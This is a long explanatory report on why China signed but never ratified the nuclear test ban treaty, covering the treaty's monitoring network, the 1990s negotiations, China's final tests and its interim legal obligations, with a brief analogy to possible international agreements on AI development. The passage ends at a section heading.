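# China's unratified signature of the nuclear test ban treaty, its monitoring stations, and what they suggest about AI commitments

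## The test ban treaty, its monitoring network and China's place in both

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force because nine of the states that must ratify it have not done so. China, one of the nine, signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it in the thirty years since. China hosts stations in the treaty's monitoring network and says it has not conducted a nuclear test since signing. The United States disputes this and alleges that China conducted a small secret test in June 2020.

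India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a ban on nuclear tests in 1954. A partial treaty in 1963 barred its members from testing in the atmosphere but still let them test underground. Negotiators in Geneva did not finish the text of a full ban until the summer of 1996. India opposed it, so Australia took the draft to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions, according to *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025), a paper from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for the treaty. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later, and 71 states signed that day.

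### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The treaty's central promise is in Article I, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) reprints. A state that joins promises never to conduct a nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion", which includes explosions for civil purposes such as excavation. It must also prevent such explosions at any place under its control, and must not encourage or take part in them elsewhere. The ban applies in every environment and to explosions of any size.

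The treaty does not, however, define a nuclear explosion, which matters because weapons laboratories work close to the borderline. When a nucleus of plutonium or uranium splits, it releases neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Let *k* be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. *N* fissions lead to *N* × *k*ⁿ fissions *n* generations later. If *k* is 0.9, the reaction is subcritical. A hundred fissions lead to ninety, then to eighty-one, and the reaction soon dies out. If *k* is above 1, the reaction is supercritical, meaning that it sustains itself and grows. It grows very fast in a weapon, where a generation lasts roughly a hundred-millionth of a second.

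In a subcritical experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to compress plutonium and study how it behaves, while keeping *k* below 1 throughout. The United States held 28 of these in Nevada between 1997 and August 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, and maintains that the treaty permits them. Russia has reportedly held some too. In a supercritical experiment, *k* exceeds 1, if only for a moment. The smallest supercritical experiments are called "hydronuclear", and their yield can be tiny compared with a weapon's. But because they release energy from a self-sustaining reaction, VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, classes them as violations of the treaty.

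The zero-yield standard allows subcritical experiments and forbids supercritical ones, though its name is a little loose because even a subcritical assembly produces some fissions. The standard owes much to the Clinton administration, which decided in 1995 to insist that the treaty also cover hydronuclear tests, a decision that the Arms Control Association counts as a key breakthrough in the talks. Because the treaty's text does not state the standard, its authority rests on what the negotiators understood. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* cites US State Department fact sheets and gives the agreed meaning as "a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind". In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, says that all five nuclear-armed states recognised under the Non-Proliferation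 Treaty, including China, read the ban this way. The testimony is mostly American, but Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, also co-wrote a 2017 essay which held that Article I applies whatever the yield.

A limit set at *k* = 1 is easier to use in law than in seismology. A seismic instrument hundreds of kilometres away records how much energy entered the ground and gives some indication of how it got there, but it does not measure *k*. Monitors outside the site may therefore struggle to distinguish a very small supercritical test from a purely chemical explosion, which makes an accusation of cheating with such small tests hard to prove or refute.

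### Signature, ratification and the 44 states

A government that signs a treaty declares its support and its intention to join. Ratification, which follows whatever approval the state's own law requires, is its formal consent to be bound. It may follow on the same day or never. Tonga signed and ratified the test ban treaty on the same day in July 2026. The United States signed on the opening day in 1996, but its Senate rejected ratification three years later by 51 votes to 48. A state that has signed but not ratified is still legally bound not to act against the treaty's object and purpose, but this duty is narrower than the treaty's full obligations.

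Under Article XIV, the test ban treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect. The *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), from CTBTO, the Vienna body preparing the treaty's verification, explains how the drafters chose the 44. They are the states that formally participated in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where the final talks took place, and that appeared on the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors.

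The formula has proved very hard to meet. In February 2026 the CTBTO (2026) counted 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, but nine Annex 2 states had not ratified. Tonga has since raised the totals to 188 and 179 (CTBTO, *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation*, 2026), but it is not an Annex 2 state, so the same nine ratifications are still needed.

| Position of the nine missing Annex 2 states | States |
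|---|---|
| Signed, never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Signed and ratified, then revoked its ratification | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

Russia, which remains a signatory, revoked its ratification on 2 November 2023, according to NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, a country-by-country record of the treaty's status. This is why older accounts list eight holdouts.

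Even if China ratified tomorrow, the treaty would not be in force, because eight ratifications would still be missing. France and Britain have both ratified, but the treaty is not yet in force for them either, so their legal position differs less from China's than the word "unratified" suggests. Unlike China, they have given their final consent in advance. China could not ratify with an exception for an activity it wanted to continue, because Article XV rules out reservations.

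### What the CTBTO may do in the meantime

The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission on 19 November 1996 so that the means of verification would be ready on the day the treaty took effect. The Commission and its secretariat, which started work in Vienna in March 1997, are what people usually mean by "the CTBTO". The permanent organisation of that name will exist only after the treaty enters into force, and would have powers that the Commission lacks. A state becomes a member of the Commission by signing the treaty, without having to ratify it. China therefore has a seat in its plenary body, which sets policy, on the same footing as states that ratified decades ago, and is entitled to the network's data.

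The Commission's two tasks are to prepare the verification system and to encourage further signatures and ratifications. It already operates the system provisionally, building and certifying stations, collecting their data around the clock and sending the results to governments. Its budget for 2025 was about $139 million, and since 1997 it has had the equivalent of some $3.1 billion to spend, around 80 per cent of it for verification.

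The treaty provides for verification in four parts. The first is the monitoring network, formally the International Monitoring System, together with the data centre in Vienna that processes its output. The second is consultation and clarification, in which a state worried about an event asks another state to explain it, directly or through the CTBTO. The third is on-site inspection, a visit by international inspectors to the place of a suspected explosion. The fourth is confidence-building measures, which could include voluntary visits by CTBTO staff to former test sites.

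The monitoring network is the only one of these that now does the job the treaty intends for it. The CTBTO can train inspectors, buy their equipment and rehearse inspections, but nobody can demand a real one until the treaty enters into force. The Executive Council, the 51-state body that would receive the demand and consider complaints of non-compliance, does not exist yet. Governments can question one another about a suspicious event, but they do so without the council's help, and no treaty in force obliges the other side to answer.

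The network itself is close to complete. The plan is for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, 337 facilities in all, and the CTBTO had certified 307 of them by July 2026. Certification is its formal finding that a facility meets the technical specifications and performs as it should. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes four kinds of sensor, chosen so that an explosion underground, under water or in the air should set off at least one of them:

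- Seismic stations, of which the plan has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary ones, record vibrations travelling through the ground and are the main means of detecting underground tests.
- Hydroacoustic stations, only 11 in number because sound carries so far in the sea, listen for explosions in or near the oceans.
- Infrasound stations, 60 of them, pick up sound waves in the air that are too low for human ears.
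- Radionuclide stations, 80 of them, sample the air for radioactive particles, and half are also to have equipment for detecting radioactive noble gases, which can leak out of an underground explosion.

Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations detect and locate a release of energy. Radionuclide stations detect radioactive products, and a characteristic mixture of these is the best evidence, short of an inspection, that an explosion was nuclear. The products of an underground test reach a station only if they escape from the ground and the wind carries them there. A small, well-sealed test might leave nothing for these stations to collect, and analysts would then have to rely on the seismic record alone.

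Host countries run the stations in cooperation with the secretariat. The stations send their data over a closed network to the data centre, which analyses them and distributes both the raw data and its results to the signatories. Governments, not the centre, judge whether anyone has broken the ban, and they may also draw on their own intelligence.

### China's position

China carried out 45 known nuclear tests between 1964 and 29 July 1996, according to both the Arms Control Association and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The Arms Control Association counts 23 of these in the atmosphere and 22 underground. By the same tally, the United States conducted 1,030 tests and the Soviet Union 715. On the day of its last test, China announced a moratorium starting the next day, and it signed the treaty eight weeks later.

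*Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article in the state-owned China Daily for the moratorium's thirtieth anniversary, gives the official view of what followed. It says that China has kept the moratorium without a break, respected the treaty's object and purpose, supported its entry into force and "advanced domestic preparations for implementation". It also says that China has conducted the fewest tests of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, but the Arms Control Association counts 45 each for China and Britain. The larger weakness is that thirty years of preparations have not led to ratification, and the article gives no date by which they might.

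Unlike a treaty obligation, a moratorium is a state's own declaration, which the state can withdraw without breaking a treaty in force. The American halt to testing, which dates from 1992, is also voluntary. Such halts came into question in late 2025, when the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. When it made its threat, the United States accused China and Russia of already testing. In February 2026 it alleged specifically that China had carried out an explosion on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, the country's old test site in Xinjiang. China called the charge groundless.

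The monitoring plan assigns China twelve facilities, and the CTBTO had certified six of them by August 2026.

An agreement to restrain the development of dangerous AI systems would require a government to endorse the restraint, let others check its compliance, and accept a duty it could not drop at will. A government can do some of these without the others. With the test ban, China has endorsed the restraint for thirty years and accepted outside checks in part, but has put off the binding duty. Judging by its signature alone would therefore lead someone to expect too much of an AI agreement with China, while judging by the missing ratification alone would overlook the monitoring stations on Chinese soil. The United States has also signed without ratifying and hosts stations, so the pattern can't be attributed to something specific to China without further evidence.

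## Why China signed and why it has not ratified

Before the test ban talks opened in Geneva in January 1994, China promised to help conclude a treaty "no later than 1996". It kept the promise but continued testing until the text was almost finished. Zou Yunhua, a senior colonel on the Chinese delegation, wrote CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* at Stanford University in 1998. It describes the talks as the first important disarmament negotiation in which China took part from beginning to end. Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000) adds that China had never before agreed with other states to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions. Earlier treaties it had joined, such as those on outer space and the seabed, had not really limited its nuclear forces.

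China's weapons scientists had doubts about a test ban from the start. According to notes in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), they pointed out at a meeting in June 1993 that the United States and Russia would still have about ten times as many weapons as Britain, France or China after 2003. They argued that a test ban would "only freeze this situation".

### What China asked for in Geneva

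The Acronym Institute, a British group that followed the talks, noted at the time that each of the nuclear powers came to Geneva with a way of protecting its arsenal from the ban. Britain and France wanted to keep the right to conduct safety tests in exceptional circumstances, while China wanted to keep peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers had once hoped to use for excavation and mining. China's chief negotiator, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not give up a potentially useful technology forever.

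A nuclear device for digging a canal is practically the same as a bomb, so a state could have used an exception for peaceful explosions to go on testing weapon designs. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history by a disarmament campaigner who reported on the talks from Geneva, shows how little support China had. At a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in May 1995, 41 states co-sponsored an Australian paper against peaceful explosions. According to the paper, the International Atomic Energy Agency had never received a request for help with one, and no member of the treaty had an active programme.

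China offered to restrict peaceful nuclear explosions to the recognised nuclear-weapon states and to let international monitors watch them. India then proposed extending the right to any state that had already conducted one, which would have included India because of its 1974 test. In February 1996 Iran suggested letting the treaty's members permit a peaceful explosion by a four-fifths majority. Several delegations liked this because they assumed no request would ever pass, until campaigners pointed out that weapons laboratories could cite the provision as a reason to keep designing devices. China then asked the other four nuclear powers for a separate article that would allow peaceful explosions if every member agreed.

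On 6 June 1996 Sha announced that China could accept a "temporary ban" on peaceful nuclear explosions. Canada helped to turn this into a clause in Article VIII, under which a review conference must consider allowing such explosions if any member asks. Every member would have to agree, first at that conference and again at an amendment conference, so the clause has almost no practical value. It did let China maintain that peaceful explosions might still be allowed one day. *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's history of the episode, lists the clause among the treaty's main elements but does not mention the need for unanimity.

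China gave up less on the treaty's scope. It had always said it opposed any permitted threshold for small tests. In March 1996, after the United States, France and Britain had accepted the zero-yield standard, China welcomed their change of position and dropped its own wording.

Agreeing on the use of national intelligence was harder. The negotiators had to decide whether a state requesting an inspection could cite its own satellites, sensors and other sources, known as "national technical means", or only data from the shared monitoring network. China feared that the few countries with such means would use them selectively. Johnson records that both China and the United States treated this question and the rules for inspections as issues that could prevent a treaty. China had wanted the network to include satellites and detectors for the electromagnetic pulse of an explosion, which would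 have given all members the same evidence, but in March 1996 Sha signalled that China would reconsider.

The final text gave national intelligence the same standing as the network's data. *The Return of Nuclear Testing* (Alam and Singh, 2026), a brief from an Indian air-power think tank, lists this as one of three disappointments Sha voiced when the talks ended. The others were the voting rule for inspections and the lack of any pledge by the nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons first.

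China got most of what it wanted on entry into force. It proposed that the treaty should take effect only after every member of the Conference on Disarmament and every state known to have nuclear reactors had ratified it. Zou explains that China aimed to bind all the states able to test, including India, Israel and Pakistan as well as the five recognised nuclear powers. The United States preferred to require only the five, and suggested that the states that had ratified could meet after two years and waive the remaining conditions. China objected that this discriminated against the five. Johnson thinks that China wanted to deal with the other four as an equal and did not want India to gain the same status or become a serious nuclear competitor.

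Some negotiators suspected that China also wanted to keep testing. Sha had said that China would stop once the treaty entered into force, so a formula that nobody could satisfy might have let it test for years. China stopped before it signed, which counts against the suspicion, although nobody in Geneva could have known that it would. Britain and Russia pushed for the formula at least as hard as China did. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told them in July 1996 that anyone who insisted on including India did not want the treaty to enter into force. Sha never called the formula a condition of China's signature, though he did set conditions on inspections and peaceful explosions.

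### The last six tests

China conducted six nuclear tests between June 1994 and July 1996, while its diplomats were negotiating the ban. One of them, with a yield of 85 to 110 kilotons, took place on 15 May 1995, four days after a conference of Non-Proliferation Treaty members had extended that treaty indefinitely, in a package that called on the nuclear powers to show "utmost restraint" in testing. According to Johnson, the Chinese military had planned the explosion for early May, in the middle of the conference, and diplomats from the other nuclear powers claimed credit for the delay.

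Gill and Medeiros calculate that China's 45 tests over 381 months average 0.118 a month, or about three in any 25 months, so six in 25 months was double the normal rate. China had tested almost exactly as fast between 1975 and 1978, with nine tests in 38 months, but it had never before tested twice a year for three years running. It had also never before tested in July or August, which are outside its usual seasons, and this suggests that the scientists were in a hurry.

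In early June 1996 China announced that it would stop testing after one more test, and at about the same time it began to give way on its main objections to the treaty. Gill and Medeiros infer that its demands over peaceful nuclear explosions and verification had partly served to slow the talks while its scientists finished their work. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits the demands having been ordinary bargaining chips, which negotiators tend to give up at the end. Johnson reports that most delegations had at first taken the demand for peaceful explosions to be a bargaining chip.

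When the treaty opened for signature that September, China was the second state to sign, after the host country.

### Four explanations of the signature

The simplest explanation is that China gave up little by signing the treaty once its scientists had their test data. China's government encouraged this reading in 1999, when it replied to the Cox Report, in which a US congressional committee had accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The government said it had no need to steal them because its own scientists had mastered the neutron bomb and warhead miniaturisation in the 1970s and 1980s.

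The scientists had given a different account before China signed. Gill and Medeiros describe a fierce internal debate in which the army and the weapons laboratories held that China was "not technically ready" to sign. They worried that the United States would pull further ahead, because it had run far more tests and had a well-funded programme for maintaining warheads without testing. They also worried that American missile defences might one day make a small Chinese force less effective. The leadership rejected their request for more tests. If Gill and Medeiros are right about that, China gave up something it valued, so it did not sign only because the treaty required little sacrifice.

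The argument that China signed to protect its reputation rests on what the Foreign Ministry told the leadership. According to interviews that Gill and Medeiros conducted, its diplomats argued that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake, and that a good image would bring calmer conditions for economic growth. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. If it had refused to sign, it would have stood apart from the other four nuclear powers and from most of the developing world, whose cause it claimed to champion. Zou also mentions a desire "to meet the trend of the modern world". Both accounts depend heavily on Chinese officials, who would naturally prefer this explanation to the alternative that China waited to sign until it had finished testing.

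The effect of pressure from non-nuclear states is easier to check, because some of that pressure involved money. Japan suspended its grant aid after the test of May 1995 and later froze it for the rest of the year, but China still tested three more times. Japan left its soft loans in place, which made up most of its official funding for China, and after China had stopped testing and signed the treaty, the two governments began negotiating a new package of about $5.3 billion. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie to the west of the Lop Nur site, formally protested, and President Jiang Zemin replied that he understood their concerns but that there was no evidence of harm. When China announced its moratorium, it said it was partly responding to the appeals of non-nuclear states. Some analysts believe that it also cancelled a test in the autumn of 1995 to protect its Japanese aid.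 If that were confirmed, it would be the best evidence that pressure changed China's actions as well as its explanations for them.

The remaining explanation is that Chinese officials learned to think differently about security. In 1996 Alastair Iain Johnston, an American scholar of Chinese foreign policy, framed the issue as "learning versus adaptation". A government that adapts changes its tactics in response to new pressures, while one that learns changes its idea of what makes it safe. Gill and Medeiros find that China's leaders justified the signature by national interest, not by a belief in cooperative security. China did gain more arms control specialists in these years, and one of them, Zou, wrote in 1994 that a comprehensive ban was "an inevitable development", but this does not show that Zou thought a ban desirable. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which might have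 spread a belief in cooperative security, did not open until 1997.

Johnston's *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, another 1996 article, suggests a way to test over a longer period whether China had learned to see restraint as a source of safety. He judged that China could already make its nuclear forces two or three times larger, and that whether it did so would depend on its doctrine, its resources, American decisions and its commitment to arms control agreements. If China had learned this, that commitment should have kept restraining it after the other obstacles weakened. China has since expanded its arsenal a great deal, to about 600 warheads by outside estimates in 2025. The test ban does not limit warhead numbers, so the expansion breaks no promise, but it does not look like the behaviour of a government that had learned to value restraint.

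A record of how many tests the laboratories asked for in 1993 and how many the leadership approved would show how much China gave up by signing. If the laboratories asked for six, it gave up little. If they asked for ten, the leaders made a real sacrifice for reputation or for relief from pressure. Alam and Singh report that China spent the last two years of testing studying weapons of low and medium yield, often between 50 and 90 kilotons, and may have run out of time, which would suggest a real sacrifice. However, their source is a 2020 commentary on a Chinese news site, not an official record. Distinguishing reputation from pressure as a motive would require evidence of what other governments offered or threatened in private. On the current evidence, the test programme best explains the timing of China's signature, and concern for its standing best explains the decision to sign.

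### What Beijing has said about ratification

Under Chinese law, the Foreign Ministry submits a signed treaty to the State Council, China's cabinet, which refers it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The committee is smaller than the full congress and meets every couple of months rather than once a year. If it votes in favour, the president ratifies the treaty and the ministry deposits the ratification document, in this case with the United Nations.

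Ratification need not take long. China signed the UN's High Seas Treaty in September 2023, and its legislature's Standing Committee approved it on 28 October 2025, according to Caixin's *China Ratifies U.N. High Seas Treaty* (2025). The Communist Party's leaders settle important questions before the Standing Committee votes on them, so legislators are very unlikely to be holding up the test ban treaty against the leadership's wishes.

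Chinese officials sounded confident about ratification at first. In October 1999, two weeks after the US Senate had rejected the treaty, Sha said there was "no question" that China would ratify and that it was "only a matter of time", The Independent reported. He added that American approval would "facilitate" the process. In September 2003 China's ambassador in Vienna, Zhang Yan, told a conference that the government was redoubling its efforts to ratify "at an early date", according to Dawn's *China assures UN of ratifying CTBT soon*. He called the matter urgent because of events in North Korea and Iran. By 2005 the government had submitted the treaty to the Standing Committee, according to a statement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

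After that the promises became vaguer. In a 2010 position paper, China's Foreign Ministry promised only to "continue to promote the ratification". In a statement from about 2013, the ministry still referred to deliberation in the congress and added that China would never become the obstacle to the treaty. In a 2021 statement published by CTBTO, China said again that it would "never be an obstacle" to entry into force. Taken literally, that is already untrue, because the treaty cannot take effect without China's ratification. The assurance would be true only if it meant that China will not be the last state to stay out, which does not require China to do anything for now.

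China's most recent statements are about preparing to implement the treaty. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) reported that its arms control director, Sun Xiaobo, had told the head of the CTBTO that China would "steadily advance the preparatory process for the implementation" of the treaty. Four days later a ministry spokesperson quoted in the Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025) spoke of preparations for fulfilling China's obligations. Neither mentioned ratification. These were short remarks on the occasion of a visit, so the omission alone does not prove a change of policy, but China could keep preparing indefinitely without ratifying.

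China has not visibly returned to the language of 2003 in the anniversary year. In its national report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in April 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called China "an important and constructive force" in arms control. In July, Yue Yuan's anniversary article in China Daily presented the moratorium itself as China's lasting contribution, and contrasted it with advancing missile defences, spreading nuclear sharing and the lapse of several arms control agreements. A reader could take that list as praise for China's restraint or as reasons for China not to give up anything more.

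### Why the delay has lasted

The explanation Chinese officials have offered most openly is that the United States has not ratified the treaty. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999, 19 votes short of the 67 needed. Sha (2014), in *US can untie the nuclear knot*, wrote that China's congress hesitated "because of US behavior", and that China "would definitely follow" if the United States ratified. He said this was his personal opinion, but he had been China's chief negotiator. He also complained that George W. Bush's administration had not even sought ratification, and that the real American aim was to preserve overwhelming nuclear superiority.

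His prediction has some precedent, since China and the United States both ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. But it remains untested for the test ban, because the United States has not ratified that treaty. Donald Trump's first administration announced in 2018 that it would not seek ratification, and in October 2025 Trump said that the United States would resume testing.

Ratifying the test ban first would not bind China while leaving the United States free, because the treaty enters into force only when the United States has ratified it too. China secured that protection in 1996, so if it is waiting for the Senate, it must have another reason. It may want something to bargain with, or it may not want to make a later return to testing more embarrassing than it already would be.

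The army has an interest in keeping the option to test. China has far fewer past tests to learn from than the United States, so it stands to gain more from each new one. Alam and Singh report that some Chinese analysts see a possible American return to testing as an opportunity as well as a threat. China's more limited testing experience is reflected in its warheads. Fallout from a Chinese test in 1976 indicated that the first stage of the weapon used about seven kilograms of plutonium, compared with an American average of four. Analysts think China still uses relatively large amounts, which makes its warheads more reliable but harder to shrink. A markedly lighter or different design would probably need new explosive tests.

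The growth of China's arsenal gives this argument only limited support, because China can build many more warheads of a type it has already tested. Alam and Singh note that its current missiles may well carry a design tested in the 1990s. China might also obtain a smaller yield by disabling the second stage of an existing warhead. Computer simulation and subcritical experiments can help maintain old designs, although they cannot fully replace test data. New tests would matter most if China wanted new kinds of warhead, for instance to fit several on one missile or to get past better American defences.

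An army in this position has a reason to oppose ratification even if it does not want to test first. If the United States broke the moratorium, China could follow, collect the data it lacks and leave Washington with most of the blame. Testing first would bring the blame on China and give India an excuse to test as well. A moratorium without ratification therefore suits the army's interests. This is only an inference from those interests, because no public Chinese document shows the army blocking the treaty after 1996.

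India explains less of China's failure to ratify than the United States does. India tested in May 1998, has never signed, and was one of the states that China most wanted to bind. A Chinese planner could reasonably object to giving up tests forever while India remained free to hold them, but the treaty cannot bind China until India ratifies, just as it cannot until the United States does. Chinese officials have also blamed Washington far more readily than New Delhi. India would matter most if the United States and the other holdouts ratified, because China would then have to decide whether it could accept India as the last state outside.

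Russia's withdrawal came much too late to have caused China's delay. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, and Vladimir Putin revoked the ratification in November 2023, when China had been a signatory for 27 years. He presented the step as a return to equal terms with the United States, and Russia said that it would not test unless the Americans did. The withdrawal may still have made Chinese ratification less likely by sparing China some embarrassment. Before it, three of the five recognised nuclear powers had ratified, which left China in the minority. Now only Britain and France have. But Russia also showed that a state can revoke its ratification before the treaty is in force, so ratifying would bind China less than its generals might fear.

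American inaction and the army's wish to keep the option of testing are the most convincing of these explanations, but they are hard to tell apart. Both predict that China will observe the moratorium and put off ratification for as long as the United States stays out of the treaty. The predictions would differ only if the Senate approved it. China would then ratify within a year or two if it had really been waiting for the United States. If it wanted to keep the option of testing, it would set new conditions, most obviously one about India.

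### What China would gain by ratifying first

Many governments have asked the nuclear powers to stop waiting for one another to ratify. In a joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they urge those that have not ratified the treaty to do so "without delay and preconditions", and predict that this would help bring it into force.

Earlier ratifications give little support to the prediction. Britain and France ratified in 1998 and Russia in 2000, yet neither China nor the United States followed. China's ratification would probably not persuade the Senate either, especially while Washington accuses China of having tested in secret. China would benefit mainly in reputation. It could say it had done its part, and the United States would find it harder to present itself as the more committed of the two.

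The drawbacks of ratifying would also be modest. The treaty would still not be in force, so China would face no inspections, and it says it has no intention of testing. It would lose its longstanding argument that the Americans should go first, and a later return to testing would look worse. A government that was certain it would never test again should find ratification attractive. China has declined to ratify for three decades, which suggests it places some value on keeping the option to test. The United States has also declined, though it has conducted more than twenty times as many tests and has less to learn from another.

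## What a signature without ratification obliges China to do

Until the test ban treaty enters into force, China's obligations could come from four sources: its signature, its moratorium, its membership of the CTBTO, and any general rule against testing that has developed from state practice. Only some of these are legally binding, and no court or council could make China comply with any of them.

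### The duty that comes with signing

A signatory's duty comes from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties. The text, which the legal archive italaw reprints, obliges a state to "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty". A state that has signed but not ratified has this duty "until it shall have made its intention clear not to become a party". A state that has ratified has it until the treaty enters into force, "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed".

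The proviso about delay therefore helps only states that have ratified. Under its wording, France could argue that thirty years is too long to wait, but China could not. To end its obligation, China would have to announce that it will not join. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, doubts that even France's argument would succeed. In *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, Carlson (2019) argues that the passage of time alone does not make a delay undue. In his view, it depends on whether the delay frustrates the treaty's purpose or the treaty has lost its relevance, and most states still observe the ban and help to monitor it.

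China has not announced that it will stay out of the treaty, and in October 2025 it voted for the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting it. The resolution passed by 168 votes to 1, with three abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against, its first ever, and explained that it was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification" (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira 2026, *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*). According to Rydberg (2024), in *Deciphering Interim Obligations Under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*, a state must express its intention not to join openly and unambiguously. The word "currently" leaves the matter open, so the statement probably does not release the United States from its obligations as a signatory.

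The Vienna Convention does not directly impose this duty on either country. Under Article 4, the convention covers only treaties that a state concludes after the convention has entered into force for that state. China joined on 3 September 1997, almost a year after it signed the test ban, according to the status list in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The United States signed the convention in 1970 but never ratified it. Article 18 therefore binds the two countries only if it also reflects customary law, the unwritten law that arises when states behave consistently in the belief that the law requires it.

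Most specialists think Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties reflects customary law, and Rydberg cites authorities going back to 1953. The State Department is less definite. It accepts "many" of the convention's provisions as customary law without specifying which. Carlson adds that a former senior official told a Senate committee in 2016 that the Senate had never approved the convention because Article 18 would let a treaty create obligations before senators had voted on it. China entered a reservation only to Article 66, on settling disputes, and did not object to Article 18, so it would find it hard to deny the rule now.

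Lawyers disagree more about which acts defeat a treaty's purpose. If the test is whether an act makes the treaty impossible or pointless to carry out, one small explosion might be allowed, since China could still stop testing on the day the treaty took effect. The legal scholar Jan Klabbers, whom Rydberg cites, has argued that the test should instead be whether the state manifestly intended to undermine the treaty.

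China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States largely answered this question for the test ban in September 2016, when they jointly declared that any nuclear explosion "would defeat the object and purpose of the CTBT". The UN Security Council recognised the statement in Resolution 2310 the same month. Carlson warns that the statement expressed the Obama administration's policy, which later administrations might not share. That weakens it as evidence of the American position more than of the Chinese one.

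This obligation would be hard to enforce. Other governments could protest or retaliate, but the International Court of Justice can decide a case between states only if both consent, and China could veto any Security Council action. The dispute clauses in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) would let the treaty's governing bodies ask the court for an advisory opinion, with the General Assembly's permission, but only after the treaty enters into force.

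### The moratorium

A government can bind itself legally by a public promise if it shows that it intends to be bound. The International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France had done so by announcing an end to its atmospheric tests. In 2016 the five powers, including China, reaffirmed their current moratoria "pending the CTBT's entry into force" but stressed that these lacked the "permanent legally binding effect" of a treaty in force. Given that statement, it would be hard to show that China intended a legal commitment. CSIS's *Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control* (2020), by Rebecca Hersman, then head of the think tank's nuclear programme, calls the moratoria "a voluntary political commitment".

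If China ended its moratorium, other states could retaliate, most obviously by testing too, but they would have no legal claim based on the moratorium itself. China would still not be free to test, because the duty that comes with signing would remain. To test lawfully, it would also have to declare that it no longer intended to join the treaty. That would be far more embarrassing than ending the moratorium, because the government has promised never to be an obstacle to the treaty. The same applies to the United States, if it accepts Article 18 as customary law.

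### Membership of the CTBTO

China's duties as a member of the CTBTO are more concrete but have little to do with whether it tests. They come from the Preparatory Commission's founding resolution and apply to all signatories. Members fund the Commission according to the UN scale of assessments, under which richer and larger economies pay more. They also cooperate in building and provisionally running the monitoring network. The Commission can make legal agreements with the states that host stations, and these may add further duties.

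It is less clear whether a host must send data continuously before the treaty enters into force. Carlson reports that some members have asked whether routine data-sharing belongs in a phase meant only to prepare the system. He thinks it does, because operators and analysts need practice with real events for the system to work from the first day. In Resolution 2310, the Security Council encouraged hosts to send data "on a testing and provisional basis" but did not order them to. If China switched off a station, other members could complain at the Commission's meetings, and the CTBTO could invoke any agreement it had with China about that station.

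Carlson also argues that by funding and operating the network for so long, the signatories have shown that they intend to be bound. In his view, a state that renounced the treaty would break its commitments to the network. If he is right, China could not leave as easily as the wording of Article 18 suggests. But he wrote the paper to find ways of strengthening the treaty, and this argument would protect the monitoring stations more than the ban on testing.

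### A customary rule against testing

A customary rule against nuclear tests would bind China whether or not it ratified the treaty. To prove that such a rule exists, a lawyer would have to show that states consistently refrain from testing and that they do so because they think the law requires it. The evidence that states refrain is fairly strong. North Korea is the only country definitely known to have tested since 1998, and the Security Council has condemned its tests.

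The second part is much weaker. In 2014, 104 states, including all five recognised nuclear powers, endorsed a statement that the moratorium had become "a de facto international norm" but that this norm "remains fragile" without a treaty in force. A government that asks for a treaty because its restraint is not yet legally binding can hardly be refraining from tests out of legal duty. Carlson concluded in 2019 that a customary rule was probably not yet firmly established. The American and Russian threats to resume testing have since made such a rule harder to argue for.

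The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for its opinion. Carlson recommends waiting until a favourable answer looks likely, since a negative one would set the treaty's supporters back. A favourable opinion would not be binding, but it would make a Chinese test harder to defend.

### Whether China accepted zero yield

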